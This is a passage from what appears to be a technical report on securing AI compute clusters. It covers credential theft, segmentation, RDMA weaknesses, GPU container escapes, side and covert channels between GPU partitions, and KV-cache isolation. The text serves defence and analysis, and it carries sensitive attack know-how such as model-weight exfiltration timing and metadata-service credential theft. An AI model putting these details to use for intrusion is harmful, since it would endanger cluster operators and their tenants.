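Tests and recent attacks suggest that intruders are often more interested in the credentials on a machine than in the machine itself. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes seven attack scenarios that he and colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red carried out for clients who wanted their defences tested. In one, the testers got into a data scientist's workstation and took the login for a cloud training service. In that service they found a notebook (an interactive document for writing and running code) containing an unencrypted credential for the server that tracked the company's models. In other scenarios, they moved from a source-code system to the machines that run training, copied models from registries, or altered stored models so that they ran the testers' code.

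All seven attacks depended on valid credentials. Giving the notebook and the model server separate identities would not have prevented the first attack, because somebody had copied a credential for one into the other. A short-lived credential that the notebook obtained when it ran would have been less useful to the testers, though they could still have used it while they controlled the data scientist's account. These were tests for paying clients, so they show that such movement works in real companies but not how often criminals attempt it.

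QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) provides evidence of what real attackers look for. It describes a network of compromised machines that the Chinese company first observed in early July 2026. The botnet searches the internet for exposed services and prioritizes AI services. On each machine it enters, the malware collects cloud keys, Kubernetes service-account tokens, configuration files and a list of available models. XLab's example of a collected record includes a token with full administrative rights over a cluster, but the cloud key beside it is a placeholder from Amazon's documentation, so the record probably illustrates the format rather than a real theft.

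The operator's control panel showed 3,811 unique Amazon keys on 10 July, but The Hacker News points out that the panel's figures contradict one another. It showed 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours, and 16 active bots in one place but 12 in another. XLab's sensors independently detected about 139 different addresses a day distributing NadMesh in early July, up from almost none in late June. This is evidence that NadMesh was spreading, but it doesn't confirm how many keys the operator stole. The kinds of credential NadMesh collects are better established, because XLab's researchers could read them in its code.

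According to Unit 42, in March 2026 a group called TeamPCP took over an automated account belonging to Aqua Security, which makes the security scanner Trivy. The group replaced 76 of the 77 published versions of a component that runs Trivy during automated software builds. Anyone who requested one of those versions by name ran the altered code, which collected credentials from the metadata service of the machine it ran on. These credentials were temporary, unlike permanent cloud keys, but they still gave the attackers whatever access the machine's role allowed.

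TeamPCP was able to do this because Aqua had not replaced all the affected credentials after a smaller breach in late February. The Hacker News similarly advises isolating a machine infected with NadMesh, immediately revoking every credential accessible from it, and removing the malware before issuing replacements. NadMesh installs copies of itself in several places, so a new key issued before all of them are removed could also be stolen.

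## Dividing the network and the high-speed fabric

A stolen credential is useful only on systems the intruder can connect to. On a flat network, every machine can connect to every other, so an intruder can try the credential everywhere. Segmentation divides the network into parts and allows only listed connections between them.

Operators can segment by zone, which separates machines with different functions, such as login nodes and storage servers. They can also segment by job, so that the nodes of one training run can't connect to those of another. Segmenting by workload limits each program to a list of allowed connections.

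In the earlier cluster of 64 nodes, with eight jobs running on eight nodes each, a flat network allows connections between 4,032 ordered pairs of nodes. Segmenting by zone leaves all of them, because the 64 nodes do the same kind of work and so share a zone. Segmenting by job leaves 448, or about 11%. Rules for each workload may not remove more pairs, but they can reduce the open ports between two nodes from thousands to a few.

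### NIST's four zones

The usual reference design for research clusters comes from the US standards agency NIST, in a publication numbered SP 800-223. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, divide a cluster into four zones:

- The access zone contains the login nodes and the machines for transferring data. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
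- The management zone contains the scheduler, the configuration servers and the logs. Only administrators can log in there.
- The computing zone contains the compute nodes.
- The data storage zone contains the shared file systems.

The design also uses several physical networks. A high-speed network connects the compute nodes to one another and to storage, while a management network connects to a small controller in each machine. An administrator can use this controller to restart the machine or install another operating system, even if the existing one has stopped responding. An intruder who reached the controllers could do the same, so the management network needs the strictest separation.

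Some connections remain between the zones. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root access on one compute node may be equivalent to root access on every system in the cluster. They also note that many sites don't put a firewall in front of their data-transfer machines because it would slow large transfers.

NIST has since adapted its general catalogue of security measures to these clusters in SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. It published a draft in May 2025 and the final version, with guidance on 60 measures, on 4 May 2026 (NIST, 2026). In the draft, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) advise operators to keep administrators' routes into the management zone separate from users' routes. Where a firewall would slow a large transfer, they suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic, which may reveal an attack but can't block it.

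The draft treats connections between a job's processes on different nodes as authorized as long as they stay within the computing zone. It adds that a cluster with several tenants may need further rules. The zones therefore protect the scheduler and storage servers from a compromised compute node better than they protect one job from another.

### A default-deny policy for a training job

On Kubernetes, operators can separate jobs with network policies, which are lists of the connections that pods may make or receive. Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, the reference page for version 1.33, explains that a namespace without any policies allows all traffic. An operator could restrict a training job like this:

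1. Create a policy that applies to every pod in the namespace and allows no connections in either direction.
2. Add a policy that lets pods with the job's label connect to one another.
3. Add a policy for each outside service that the job needs, such as the name service that finds other machines' addresses.

A connection between two pods works only if the sender's policies allow it to leave and the receiver's policies allow it to arrive. Policies can only add permissions, so if one allows all incoming traffic, no other policy, including the default-deny rule, can restrict that traffic until someone deletes the broad policy.

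The table lists the main connections of a typical PyTorch job. The last column is inferred from how Kubernetes usually starts pods and attaches storage.

| Connection | Purpose | Can a pod's network policy restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each rank to rank 0's store | Finding the other ranks | Yes, to one port |
| Rank to rank over TCP | Setting up NCCL, and Gloo's data | Yes, but usually with all ports open within the job |
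| Rank to rank over the high-speed fabric | Gradients and activations | Usually not |
| Rank to the name service | Finding addresses | Yes |
| Node to shared storage | Training data and checkpoints | No, if the node mounts the storage for the pod |
| Node to the image registry | Downloading the container image | No, because the node does this before the pod starts |

The policy therefore covers little of the job's data. Many training pods also use the node's own network address to reach the fabric directly, and most network plugins (the add-ons that enforce the policies) then ignore rules written for those pods. Some plugins don't support policies, but Kubernetes still accepts a policy that will have no effect, so an operator should test that a forbidden connection fails.

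Policies also weaken once an intruder has root on a node, because the plugin typically enforces them in that node's operating system, where root can remove them. The rules on the receiving nodes still apply, which is a good reason to restrict incoming as well as outgoing connections.

### Red Hat's isolation for Ray

Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform applies this kind of isolation automatically. According to Red Hat, version 3.0 gives every new Ray cluster three protections. Network policies restrict traffic to the cluster's own pods. Mutual TLS authenticates and encrypts Ray's internal communication, using certificates that the platform issues. Users reach the dashboard through their existing OpenShift login.

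Suppose two teams each run a Ray cluster. Network policies stop an intruder in the first cluster from connecting to the second. If an administrator deletes those policies by mistake, the intruder can connect but has no certificate that the second cluster accepts. A stranger on the company network can't submit jobs through the dashboard, the route attackers used in ShadowRay.

The intruder can still use the certificate of the pod they control, so the other seven nodes of the first cluster remain at risk. The main advantage over ordinary Ray is that researchers get network policies without needing to know anything about them. Red Hat's description of its own product doesn't include tests by an attacker.

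### Outbound traffic

Rules for incoming connections don't stop an intruder from sending data out. Kubernetes controls incoming and outgoing traffic separately, so if a namespace has a default-deny policy only for incoming traffic, its pods can still connect to any address on the internet.

In its general catalogue, NIST tells operators to connect to external networks only through managed interfaces (CSF Tools' *SC*). One stricter option, reproduced in *SC-7 Boundary Protection*, is to send outbound traffic through proxy servers that authenticate the caller. A proxy makes outside connections on behalf of internal machines and can record each one. It can also filter destinations by domain name, which helps with services whose IP addresses change often, whereas Kubernetes' standard policies can restrict outside destinations only by IP address.

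A list of permitted destinations doesn't control what an intruder sends to them. If a job may upload results to a public storage service, an intruder may be able to upload the model to their own account on the same service. A site for downloading packages can also be a way out of the cluster, and the July 2026 intrusion, described later, used a package service as a route. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping an internal copy of the packages, which a separate machine updates and the nodes can only read.

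Limits on bandwidth work differently, because they rely on the size of the model. The two-trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier takes up four terabytes. The time needed to copy it out depends on the total outbound speed:

| Outbound limit | Time to send four terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | About 5 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 9 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 37 days |

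A model server can often work under a tight bandwidth limit because text is small. A thousand users who each receive ten words per second need about half a megabit per second for the text itself, although the formatting around each word can add much more. Training clusters are harder to limit if they regularly copy checkpoints to another site, but the operator can allow high speed to that site alone and keep the limit for every other destination.

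The limit has to apply to the whole cluster, not to each node separately. If each of 64 nodes may send 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls all of them can send out the model in about 14 hours. The intruder can also shrink the model first by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen. This cuts its size to one terabyte and the transfer time from 37 days to about nine, probably with some loss of quality. A bandwidth limit gives the defenders time, which is useful only if somebody notices the transfer.

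### Why a firewall may not see the fabric

Much of the traffic between nodes uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory. A write goes roughly like this:

1. The receiving program registers a block of memory with its network card and gets a memory key for it.
2. The program sends the block's address and key to its partner on the other machine.
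3. The partner tells its own card what to send. The card takes the data directly from memory and sends it in packets, with the address and the key at the start of the write.
4. The receiving card checks the key and writes the data into the block.

A presentation at Netdev, a Linux networking conference, shows that the receiving machine's processor takes no part in the last step. This makes RDMA fast, but it also prevents a firewall in the operating system from inspecting the data. SP 800-223 warns that direct access between nodes may bypass the protections of the operating system's kernel. The data doesn't pass through a separate firewall on the office network either, because the fabric has its own switches.

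InfiniBand is one common fabric for RDMA. The main alternative, RoCE, carries RDMA in ordinary Ethernet packets, so a switch can filter it by address and port. But RoCE uses the same port number for all its traffic, so a simple rule can only allow or block all RDMA between two machines, and can't distinguish a gradient update from an intruder's attempt to read a neighbour's memory.

*Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (2020) lists the inability to audit data accesses as one problem with moving storage to RDMA. This makes a break-in harder to investigate, because the operator may know which nodes were connected but not which memory the intruder read.

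### Partition keys and memory keys

InfiniBand segments a network using partitions. A program called the subnet manager assigns each port to one or more partitions, and every ordinary data packet carries a partition key. The receiving card drops a packet if the key doesn't match any of its partitions. Switches can make the same check, which is safer when an intruder has root on a node and might be able to tamper with its card.

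A partition key is a 16-bit number that travels unencrypted, so its protection depends on the network cards and switches enforcing partition assignments rather than on secrecy. The subnet manager, which makes those assignments, is therefore part of the control plane, and an intruder who takes it over can put any node in any partition.

One bit of the key marks a port as a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with one another. In the cluster with eight jobs, an operator could give each job a partition in which its eight nodes are full members. Another partition could connect all 64 nodes to storage, with the storage servers as full members and the compute nodes as limited ones. Every node could then read its data but could not connect to other jobs through the storage partition.

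Inside a partition, the main remaining check is the memory key, which works like a short password for one block of memory. Anyone who can read the traffic can read the key. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such keys give only weak protection against an attacker on the network, who could also alter packets in transit. If the memory being written contained a program, altered packets could let the attacker run code on the receiving machine.

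### ReDMArk and later defences

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of these weaknesses, examined the design of InfiniBand-based systems and the network cards that implement it. It found the existing protections insufficient against attackers on the network and on the connected machines. Taranov (2021) summarises the work as ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight proposed defences, under four sets of assumptions about the attacker.

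In one attack, the researchers inserted packets into a connection by impersonating one of its endpoints. In another, they accessed memory without permission. Others interrupted connections or used up a card's resources, which could stall a training job in which every rank waits for the rest.

The protocols had no built-in encryption or authentication, and the memory keys were not random enough to serve as secrets. Some programs also put all their connections in a single protection domain, the group within which a card accepts a memory key. If a program has one domain for ten clients, a client that learns another's key may be able to use it over its own connection. Separate domains would prevent this without new hardware, but developers would have to change their programs.

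The researchers demonstrated these attacks on equipment available at the time. Newer cards may generate better keys, but that alone doesn't stop someone who can read the keys from the traffic.

Later research found that even a user without root access could insert packets into other connections on the same network card. Taranov lists four remedies from 2022: adding the sender's connection number to each packet, authenticating in the application, securing the transport itself, and detecting false packets in the network. The first requires changes to the standard and the hardware, so an operator with existing equipment would probably have to start with one of the others.

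Xing, Hsu and colleagues took the network approach in a 2022 system called Bedrock. It uses programmable network hardware to check where RDMA packets come from, control access and keep logs. The machines need no new network cards, operating systems or RDMA libraries, and in the researchers' experiments data still moved at normal RDMA speed. The researchers list missing records among RDMA's main weaknesses, along with poor authentication and access controls that are easy to bypass. Bedrock's logs address the missing records.

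Vendors have moved security work onto network cards with their own processors, such as Amazon's Nitro and AMD's Pensando. The card runs separately from the host's operating system, so it can keep enforcing rules after an intruder gets root on the host. In a Kubernetes cluster, that intruder could remove the node's own network policies but not those on the card. This protection requires the card to refuse configuration from the host. The system that configures all the cards becomes an attractive target, because an intruder who controls it can remove the rules everywhere.

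### The cost of encryption

Encryption would protect memory keys and data from anyone reading the traffic. The overhead depends largely on which part of the machine does the encrypting. A node with eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second, one for each GPU, sends 400 gigabytes per second at full speed. If one processor core can encrypt four gigabytes per second, the node would need 100 cores for outgoing data and about as many for incoming data. The data would also have to pass through the processor, which would remove much of the benefit of RDMA.

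This makes the network card a more practical place for encryption. Taranov and colleagues designed sRDMA, a protocol that authenticates and encrypts messages on the card, and implemented it on programmable cards. Researchers have also built an RDMA design for programmable cards that runs at 100 gigabits per second, with throughput and latency comparable to commercial cards, and extended it with encryption. But each port in the example is four times as fast. Bedrock's lack of slowdown doesn't show how much encryption would slow traffic either, because Bedrock checks packets without encrypting them.

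In the 2025 draft of SP 800-234, Guo and colleagues say that encrypting internal connections may not be practical yet and suggest using private networks with no route to the outside instead. They expect that better hardware and software may change this. Their advice is reasonable for gradients on the fastest links, but much less so for a job submission or a request for a secret, which is small enough for an ordinary processor to encrypt without noticeable delay.

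### Isolation or authentication

NIST's SP 800-207, published in 2020, sets out a different approach called zero trust. A service that follows it checks the caller's identity and permissions even when a request comes from the internal network. Haddock (2025), in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*, notes that the US government has required its agencies to plan and implement zero trust since 2022, and that doing so in research clusters costs money and reduces performance.

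PyTorch's and vLLM's developers instead tell operators to use an isolated network. Supporters can point out that isolation needs no software changes and adds almost no overhead to each message. It also protects a service with a flaw in the code that runs before login, because an intruder outside the segment can't send it anything. The argument against isolation is that it fails completely once an intruder is inside the segment, and that segments tend to grow as people add exceptions.

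The two approaches stop different attacks:

| Situation | Isolated network for each job | Authentication of every request |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder outside the job has no credential | Stops the intruder | Stops the intruder |
| An intruder outside the job has stolen a valid credential | Stops the intruder | Doesn't help until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
| A service has a flaw in the code that runs before login | Protects it from outsiders | Doesn't help |
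| An intruder inside the job wants to use a service without permission | Doesn't help | Stops the intruder |
| An intruder controls a member with valid permissions | Limits the intruder to the segment | Limits the intruder to those permissions |

Operators can sensibly combine isolation and authentication in one cluster by isolating each job's fabric and authenticating every request that leaves the job. Ranks within a job exchange huge amounts of data and usually act for the same user, so authenticating every message between them adds a lot of overhead but does little to separate users. The job has fewer connections to the scheduler, the registry and storage, and a mistake there can expose other tenants.

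The SP 800-234 draft makes a similar compromise for logins. Users need multi-factor authentication to enter the cluster, but can then move between nodes under the same identity without repeating it. They need it again to switch to another identity. This may stop an intruder with a researcher's session from logging in as an administrator, but not from logging in to other nodes the researcher can use.

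### Shared services that reconnect the segments

Even well-separated jobs usually share storage, a name service, a registry and monitoring. If one of these services can change or command the nodes, an intruder who takes it over can move from one segment to all the others.

Jobs in separate partitions remain connected if they share storage, such as a checkpoint directory. Guo and colleagues warn in SP 800-223 that a hostile machine that can mount a shared file system may have complete control of its data and may gain rights in other zones. They therefore advise against mounting the file system outside its security boundary unless the protocol properly authenticates users.

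Suppose the 64-node cluster is divided into eight segments of eight nodes, and an intruder in any segment has a 10% chance of taking over a shared service that can control every node. The intruder then reaches an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 64, or about 14 nodes. If there are five such services and the chances are independent, the intruder has a 41% chance of taking over at least one, and the average rises to about 31 nodes. Adding services can therefore undo much of the benefit of segmentation even if every firewall rule works as intended.

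The operator can run a separate copy of a service for each tenant, which requires more machines and maintenance. If tenants share a registry instead, the operator can let compute nodes download images but allow only the build system to add them. Monitoring is safer if the nodes send measurements to a collector that cannot log in to them or run commands on them, because an intruder who takes over the collector can then falsify the measurements but has no direct way to control the nodes.

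## Isolating users who share machines and GPUs

Segmentation controls connections between machines, so it can't isolate tenants whose programs run on the same machine. Providers often put tenants together to save money, because a small model may need only part of a GPU and a node with eight GPUs can serve many customers at once. Isolation then depends on the software and hardware inside the node.

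An intruder who gets past that separation may gain control of the node, or may only learn something about another tenant. Taking control of the node adds edges to the access graph from one tenant to everything on the node. A leak adds an edge only if it exposes a working credential.

### From containers to whole machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes. The operating system gives each container its own view of files, network connections and running programs, but all containers on a node share the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A tenant can get root on the node by exploiting a flaw in the kernel or in the software that sets up containers.

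Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it some of the node's memory and a set of simulated devices. Lightweight virtual machines keep only a few of these devices, so they start quickly and give a hostile tenant less to attack. A tenant with root inside one virtual machine still has to break the hypervisor to reach the others. GPUs complicate this because they can read and write the node's memory directly. A provider that gives a virtual machine a whole GPU also relies on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory each device can access.

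Tenants who rent whole machines use them one after another. Between tenants, the provider has to erase the disks, reinstall the software and check the firmware, or something from the previous tenant may remain on the machine.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units and its own share of memory and cache. With time-sharing, the GPU runs the tenants' programs in turn. Each program has separate memory addresses but no reserved share of the cache, so tenants can slow each other down and may learn something about each other from the delays.

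| Arrangement | What the tenants share | What has to fail for one tenant to control another's work |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | The kernel and the container software | Either of these |
| Lightweight virtual machines | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor, or the IOMMU if there is a GPU |
| Whole machines | The hardware, at different times | The provider's cleaning process |
| GPU partitions | One GPU and usually its driver | The GPU's partitioning or the driver |
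| Time-sharing on a GPU | The whole GPU and its driver | The driver or the GPU's memory protection |

Providers often combine these arrangements, and a strong one doesn't make up for a weak one. For example, if two tenants have separate GPU partitions but run in containers on the same node, a tenant who escapes their container and gets root also controls the GPU driver. The partitions then offer the other tenant little protection.

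### One component on many AI clouds

A container normally can't use a GPU, because the GPU's driver and device files belong to the host (the machine that runs the container). The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes them available to the container, running on the host with high privileges as each container starts. It also handles files and settings from the container's image, which the tenant may have built. The toolkit therefore has to treat everything in the image as potentially hostile, but it failed to do so in two cases.

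Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. An attacker who controlled a container image could read the host's entire file system and then take over the machine with root rights. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, released on 26 September. Wiz estimated that it affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Wiz sells cloud security products, and the figure may reflect the systems it monitors, but the Toolkit is widespread. It comes preinstalled in many AI platforms, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs it automatically on Kubernetes clusters.

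CVE-2025-23266 let a tenant run code as root on the host, because a privileged helper there accepted settings from the tenant's image. Wiz's researchers demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's bulletin of 15 July, which rates it 9.0 out of 10. Version 1.17.8 of the Toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who could not upgrade immediately could switch off the helper.

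Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator as affected, while NVIDIA's bulletin lists it as the fixed version. The bulletin is more reliable here because NVIDIA made the fix.

Firewalls give little protection against either flaw, because the attack arrives inside an image that the node fetches and runs. Wiz therefore advises operators to start by patching the nodes that run images from untrusted sources, whether or not those nodes are exposed to the internet. A tenant who rents a whole machine is also at risk if they run a malicious image from a public registry.

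All the nodes in a 64-node GPU cluster probably run the same version of the Toolkit. A malicious tenant limited to one small job at a time gets root on one node with the first job. If the scheduler places later jobs on other nodes, the tenant can take over those nodes the same way, without stealing a credential or crossing a firewall.

Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier between tenants, such as virtualization, in case container isolation fails. If each tenant's containers run in that tenant's own virtual machine, the Toolkit runs there too. A tenant who exploits it gets root on a virtual machine holding only their own work, and would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach other tenants. OpenAI's move to virtual-machine sandboxes, described later with the July 2026 intrusion, rests on similar reasoning.

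### What tenants' models could reach in 2024

Wiz's researchers had turned to the Toolkit after studying AI providers that ran customers' models in containers on shared machines. In April 2024, Wiz published its findings about Hugging Face, where anyone could upload a model and try it on the company's machines. Many models used the unsafe pickle format. Hugging Face scanned these files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran the marked files because so many users depended on the format.

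Wiz researchers uploaded a private model that ran their own code, which gave them control of a pod in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. From the pod, they contacted the node's metadata service and obtained the node's identity. They used that identity to list all the pods in the cluster and read secrets that would have let them move further. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. In the steps Wiz published, the researchers got out of the container by using the node's cloud identity and did not need a kernel flaw, although Wiz calls this a container escape.

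They also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications. Running applications were well isolated, but the machine that built an application's image was less so, because it could access an internal registry that also held other customers' images. The researchers could download and overwrite all of these images. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application without running code on the same machine.

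Wiz advised Hugging Face to require authentication on the internal registry and to limit how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can travel. With a limit of one hop, the reply reaches the node but normally not a pod behind the node's internal network. A pod that uses the node's own network address would still receive it. Wiz reports that Hugging Face strengthened its platform, and Hugging Face announced that it had begun using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and monitor its cloud settings.

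In May 2024, Wiz published similar findings on Replicate, a service for running models. An uploaded model shared a network with one of Replicate's programs, which let the researchers reach a queue of many customers' requests. They could have read or changed other customers' prompts and results. Replicate responded by encrypting internal traffic and restricting the network privileges of customers' containers.

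In July 2024 Wiz reported flaws in SAP AI Core, a service where customers train and run models. A training job could get around the network restrictions and reach internal services that required no login. From there, Wiz's researchers obtained customers' cloud credentials, write access to SAP's image registries and administrator rights over the cluster. SAP had fixed the flaws before Wiz published its report.

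In each case, the researchers escaped their container's environment through an internal service that trusted its callers too much. Running each model in its own virtual machine would not have been enough if that machine had kept the same network access and cloud identity. The findings are more than two years old, and the providers have since changed the systems involved, but operators can still make the same mistakes on a new cluster.

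### Leaks between GPU partitions

Tenants on the same hardware can affect each other's speed even when no component fails. A program can sometimes measure these effects to infer what a neighbouring program is doing, which is known as a side channel. In a covert channel, two cooperating programs use the same effects to send each other messages. Neither channel lets an intruder take control of a neighbouring program.

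In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found both kinds of channel between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a 72-core processor with a GPU. They assumed the attacker and victim each have a container and a GPU partition on the same module. The attacker needs only ordinary user rights and permission to run GPU programs.

The GH200 lets a GPU program use data in the main processor's memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU:

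1. A hardware counter records how often the GPU reads from each two-megabyte range of main memory.
2. After 256 reads, the hardware alerts the GPU driver.
3. The driver moves the 64-kilobyte page that the program read last into the GPU's own memory, where later reads are faster.

The GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all partitions share them. If a neighbour reads from enough other ranges, the hardware reassigns the attacker's counter, so the attacker's page does not move when it should. The containers also share one driver, so the page moves later than usual when the driver is busy with a neighbour's request. The attacker can detect either effect by timing reads from the page.

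Two cooperating programs could send 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. Using two sets of counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second and the share of wrong bits to about 5%. A channel based on the driver's delays reached 8,100 bits per second but worked in only about half of the attempts.

At 8,500 bits per second, sending the four-terabyte model from earlier sections would take about 119 years, but sending a 1,000-character access token would take about a second. An intruder on an isolated network could pass a credential to an accomplice in the next partition without a firewall detecting it. The intruder must already have the credential, because a covert channel only transmits it.

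The side channels reveal less. By measuring the driver's delays, the researchers identified which of 25 GPU programs a neighbour was running about 94% of the time, and did nearly as well with 20 language models. They could also distinguish 25 processor benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, even though the victim wasn't using the GPU at all. For one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, they estimated the combined length of prompt and answer to within 4.6 tokens on average. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

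These results depend on favourable conditions. The attacker's classifier chose from a list of programs it had been trained on, but a real neighbour might be running something else. When the researchers trained it on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy for the 20 language models fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. That test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which happens only once on a server that runs for weeks. The length estimate assumed one request at a time and used the signal produced when the program shut down afterwards. A busy server that handles many requests at once would be much harder to spy on.

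NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It calls the leak coarse and says that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require a shared connection. The demonstrated leak is indeed coarse, since the attacker learns which model is running and roughly how long an answer is, but none of the text. But NVIDIA advertises MIG's isolation as complete, and a customer who relies on that claim would want to know about the shared counters. The researchers also expect that an attacker could estimate to within 5% how many times a victim reads a range of memory, which might reveal more.

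NVIDIA could close the channel through the counters by reserving some of them for each partition. The driver is harder to separate. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it doesn't support Arm processors such as the one in the GH200. Even with separate drivers, the delays might appear in the program that manages the virtual GPUs.

There is evidence beyond PAGE404 that MIG partitions share some hardware. Zhang et al. showed that they share a store of recent address translations, and Gu et al. found that some information still leaks between the partitions' separate caches. Some defences check a GPU's performance counters for signs of such attacks. MIG divides those counters by partition too, so a monitor in the victim's partition would probably miss an attacker in another, though a monitor on the host might detect activity in both.

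Rowhammer attacks can do more than leak data. An attacker reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* first demonstrated this on GPUs with GDDR memory, where the changed bits made machine-learning models less accurate. *GPUBreach* and *GeForge* corrupted the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. Changing these records can give an attacker access that the system never granted. *GPUThor* produced usable bit changes even on GPUs with error correction, which many operators would have expected to prevent them.

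Large training GPUs generally use HBM, a different type of memory, so results on GDDR don't automatically apply to them. An operator should treat a working attack on page tables like a container escape, and install fixes for the affected GPUs or stop sharing them. A side channel that reveals the name of another tenant's model may be an acceptable risk for many tenants.

### Users inside one model server

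Customers who share a model server are usually even less isolated from each other. The server processes their requests together, and only its own records show which data belongs to which customer.

The most sensitive of that data is the KV cache, the model's stored results for each conversation. vLLM divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to each request. If the table is wrong, the GPU calculates one user's answer from another user's conversation. The GPU can't detect the mistake because it runs the same calculation on whatever memory addresses it receives.

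In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known flaw in a version of vLLM to take control of the server, then made it use the first request's cache blocks for every request. Two test users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and the server greeted both as Alice. A bug can have a similar effect without an attacker. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after an error in a different kind of cache let some users see the titles of other people's chats.

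GIFT, the researchers' defence, takes control of the GPU away from the model server. A small program called the monitor runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only program that can use the GPU. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the user's own key.
2. The model server schedules the request without being able to read it, and asks the monitor to run each calculation.
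3. The monitor decrypts the tokens and records which user owns each part of the GPU's memory.
4. Before each calculation, it checks that the private inputs all belong to one user. If so, it marks the output as that user's. If a calculation would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses to run it.
5. It encrypts the answer with the owner's key before returning it to the server.

In the example with Alice and Bob, the monitor would not calculate Bob's answer from Alice's cache. An intruder who controls the server and reads its memory would find only encrypted text.

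Tracking every instruction on a GPU can make programs several times slower. Shi and colleagues avoided this by studying each type of calculation in advance and writing a rule for how ownership passes from its inputs to its outputs. The main processor can apply the rule while the GPU is still doing earlier work. They wrote rules for 29 families of calculations, enough for models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They also adapted two model servers, vLLM and DistServe, changing fewer than 120 lines of code in each.

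On a machine with eight A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced vLLM's throughput by at most 4.1% and DistServe's by at most 2.3%. A version that uses confidential computing, explained in the next section, also protects the data from the cloud provider. Its throughput was up to 10.7% lower than an unprotected server's, mostly because of the overhead of confidential computing. The researchers tested that version on a single H100, so the overhead on a large cluster is less certain.

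The monitor is only 5,600 lines long, but GIFT also depends on the hypervisor and on NVIDIA's much larger driver. People still have to help write each rule, and the rule may be only approximate for calculations whose code the vendor doesn't publish, as some don't. Operators would also need new software on users' devices. A server that checks prompts for forbidden content or carries out tool calls needs readable text, so the operator would have to move those functions to a trusted place.

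GIFT doesn't address side channels, and model servers can create one by deliberately sharing cached data between users. If a new prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored results and answer sooner. A user could guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests somebody has recently sent the same words. This method can only test guesses, so it is most useful when there are few plausible prompts, for example when the prompt is a standard form with one blank.

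Operators can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each tenant, though this means repeating some calculations. The extra computation may be small. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, recorded one developer's use of a coding agent on a company's own GPUs and found that the cache supplied 86.4% of the prompt tokens. Coding agents repeatedly send the same instructions and files, so most of that saving probably came from the developer's own earlier requests and would remain with a private cache.

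### Dedicated or shared hardware

A tenant with dedicated machines avoids most of these risks but pays for the hours when the GPUs are idle. Peng and colleagues compared the total cost of the same developer's own system, which used a group of four GPUs in Taiwan, with the cost of buying access to Claude from Anthropic. The system cost 40.1% less than Claude with shared GPUs and 43.8% more with GPUs reserved for the developer. The system therefore cost about 2.4 times as much with reserved GPUs as with shared ones.

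That is close to the worst case for dedicated hardware, because one developer can't keep four large GPUs busy. The developer was also sharing with colleagues, who may be more trustworthy than strangers on a public cloud. A tenant who trains a large model already fills whole nodes for weeks, and would pay little or nothing extra to reserve them.

The extra hardware needed to give each tenant its own nodes depends mainly on how many GPUs each tenant needs. Suppose eight tenants each need two and a half nodes' worth of GPUs. They fit on 20 nodes if they can share. If they can't, each needs three nodes, for a total of 24, which is 20% more. If each tenant needs only a tenth of a node, separating them takes eight nodes instead of one.

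For tenants that small, a virtual machine with its own GPU is a reasonable compromise. A tenth of an eight-GPU node is 0.8 of a GPU, so the eight tenants still fit on one node with a GPU each. They no longer share a kernel, a GPU driver or a GPU, and an intruder would have to defeat the hypervisor or the IOMMU to move between tenants inside the node.

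## Proving a node's state with hardware attestation

A tenant with dedicated virtual machines still depends on the provider's hypervisor, which can normally read and change everything in the machines' memory. Nodes working on the same job similarly depend on one another. A valid certificate identifies a node but, like SPIRE's usual node attestation, doesn't show what software is using the node's key. An intruder with root could replace the model server with an altered one and keep using the same certificate.

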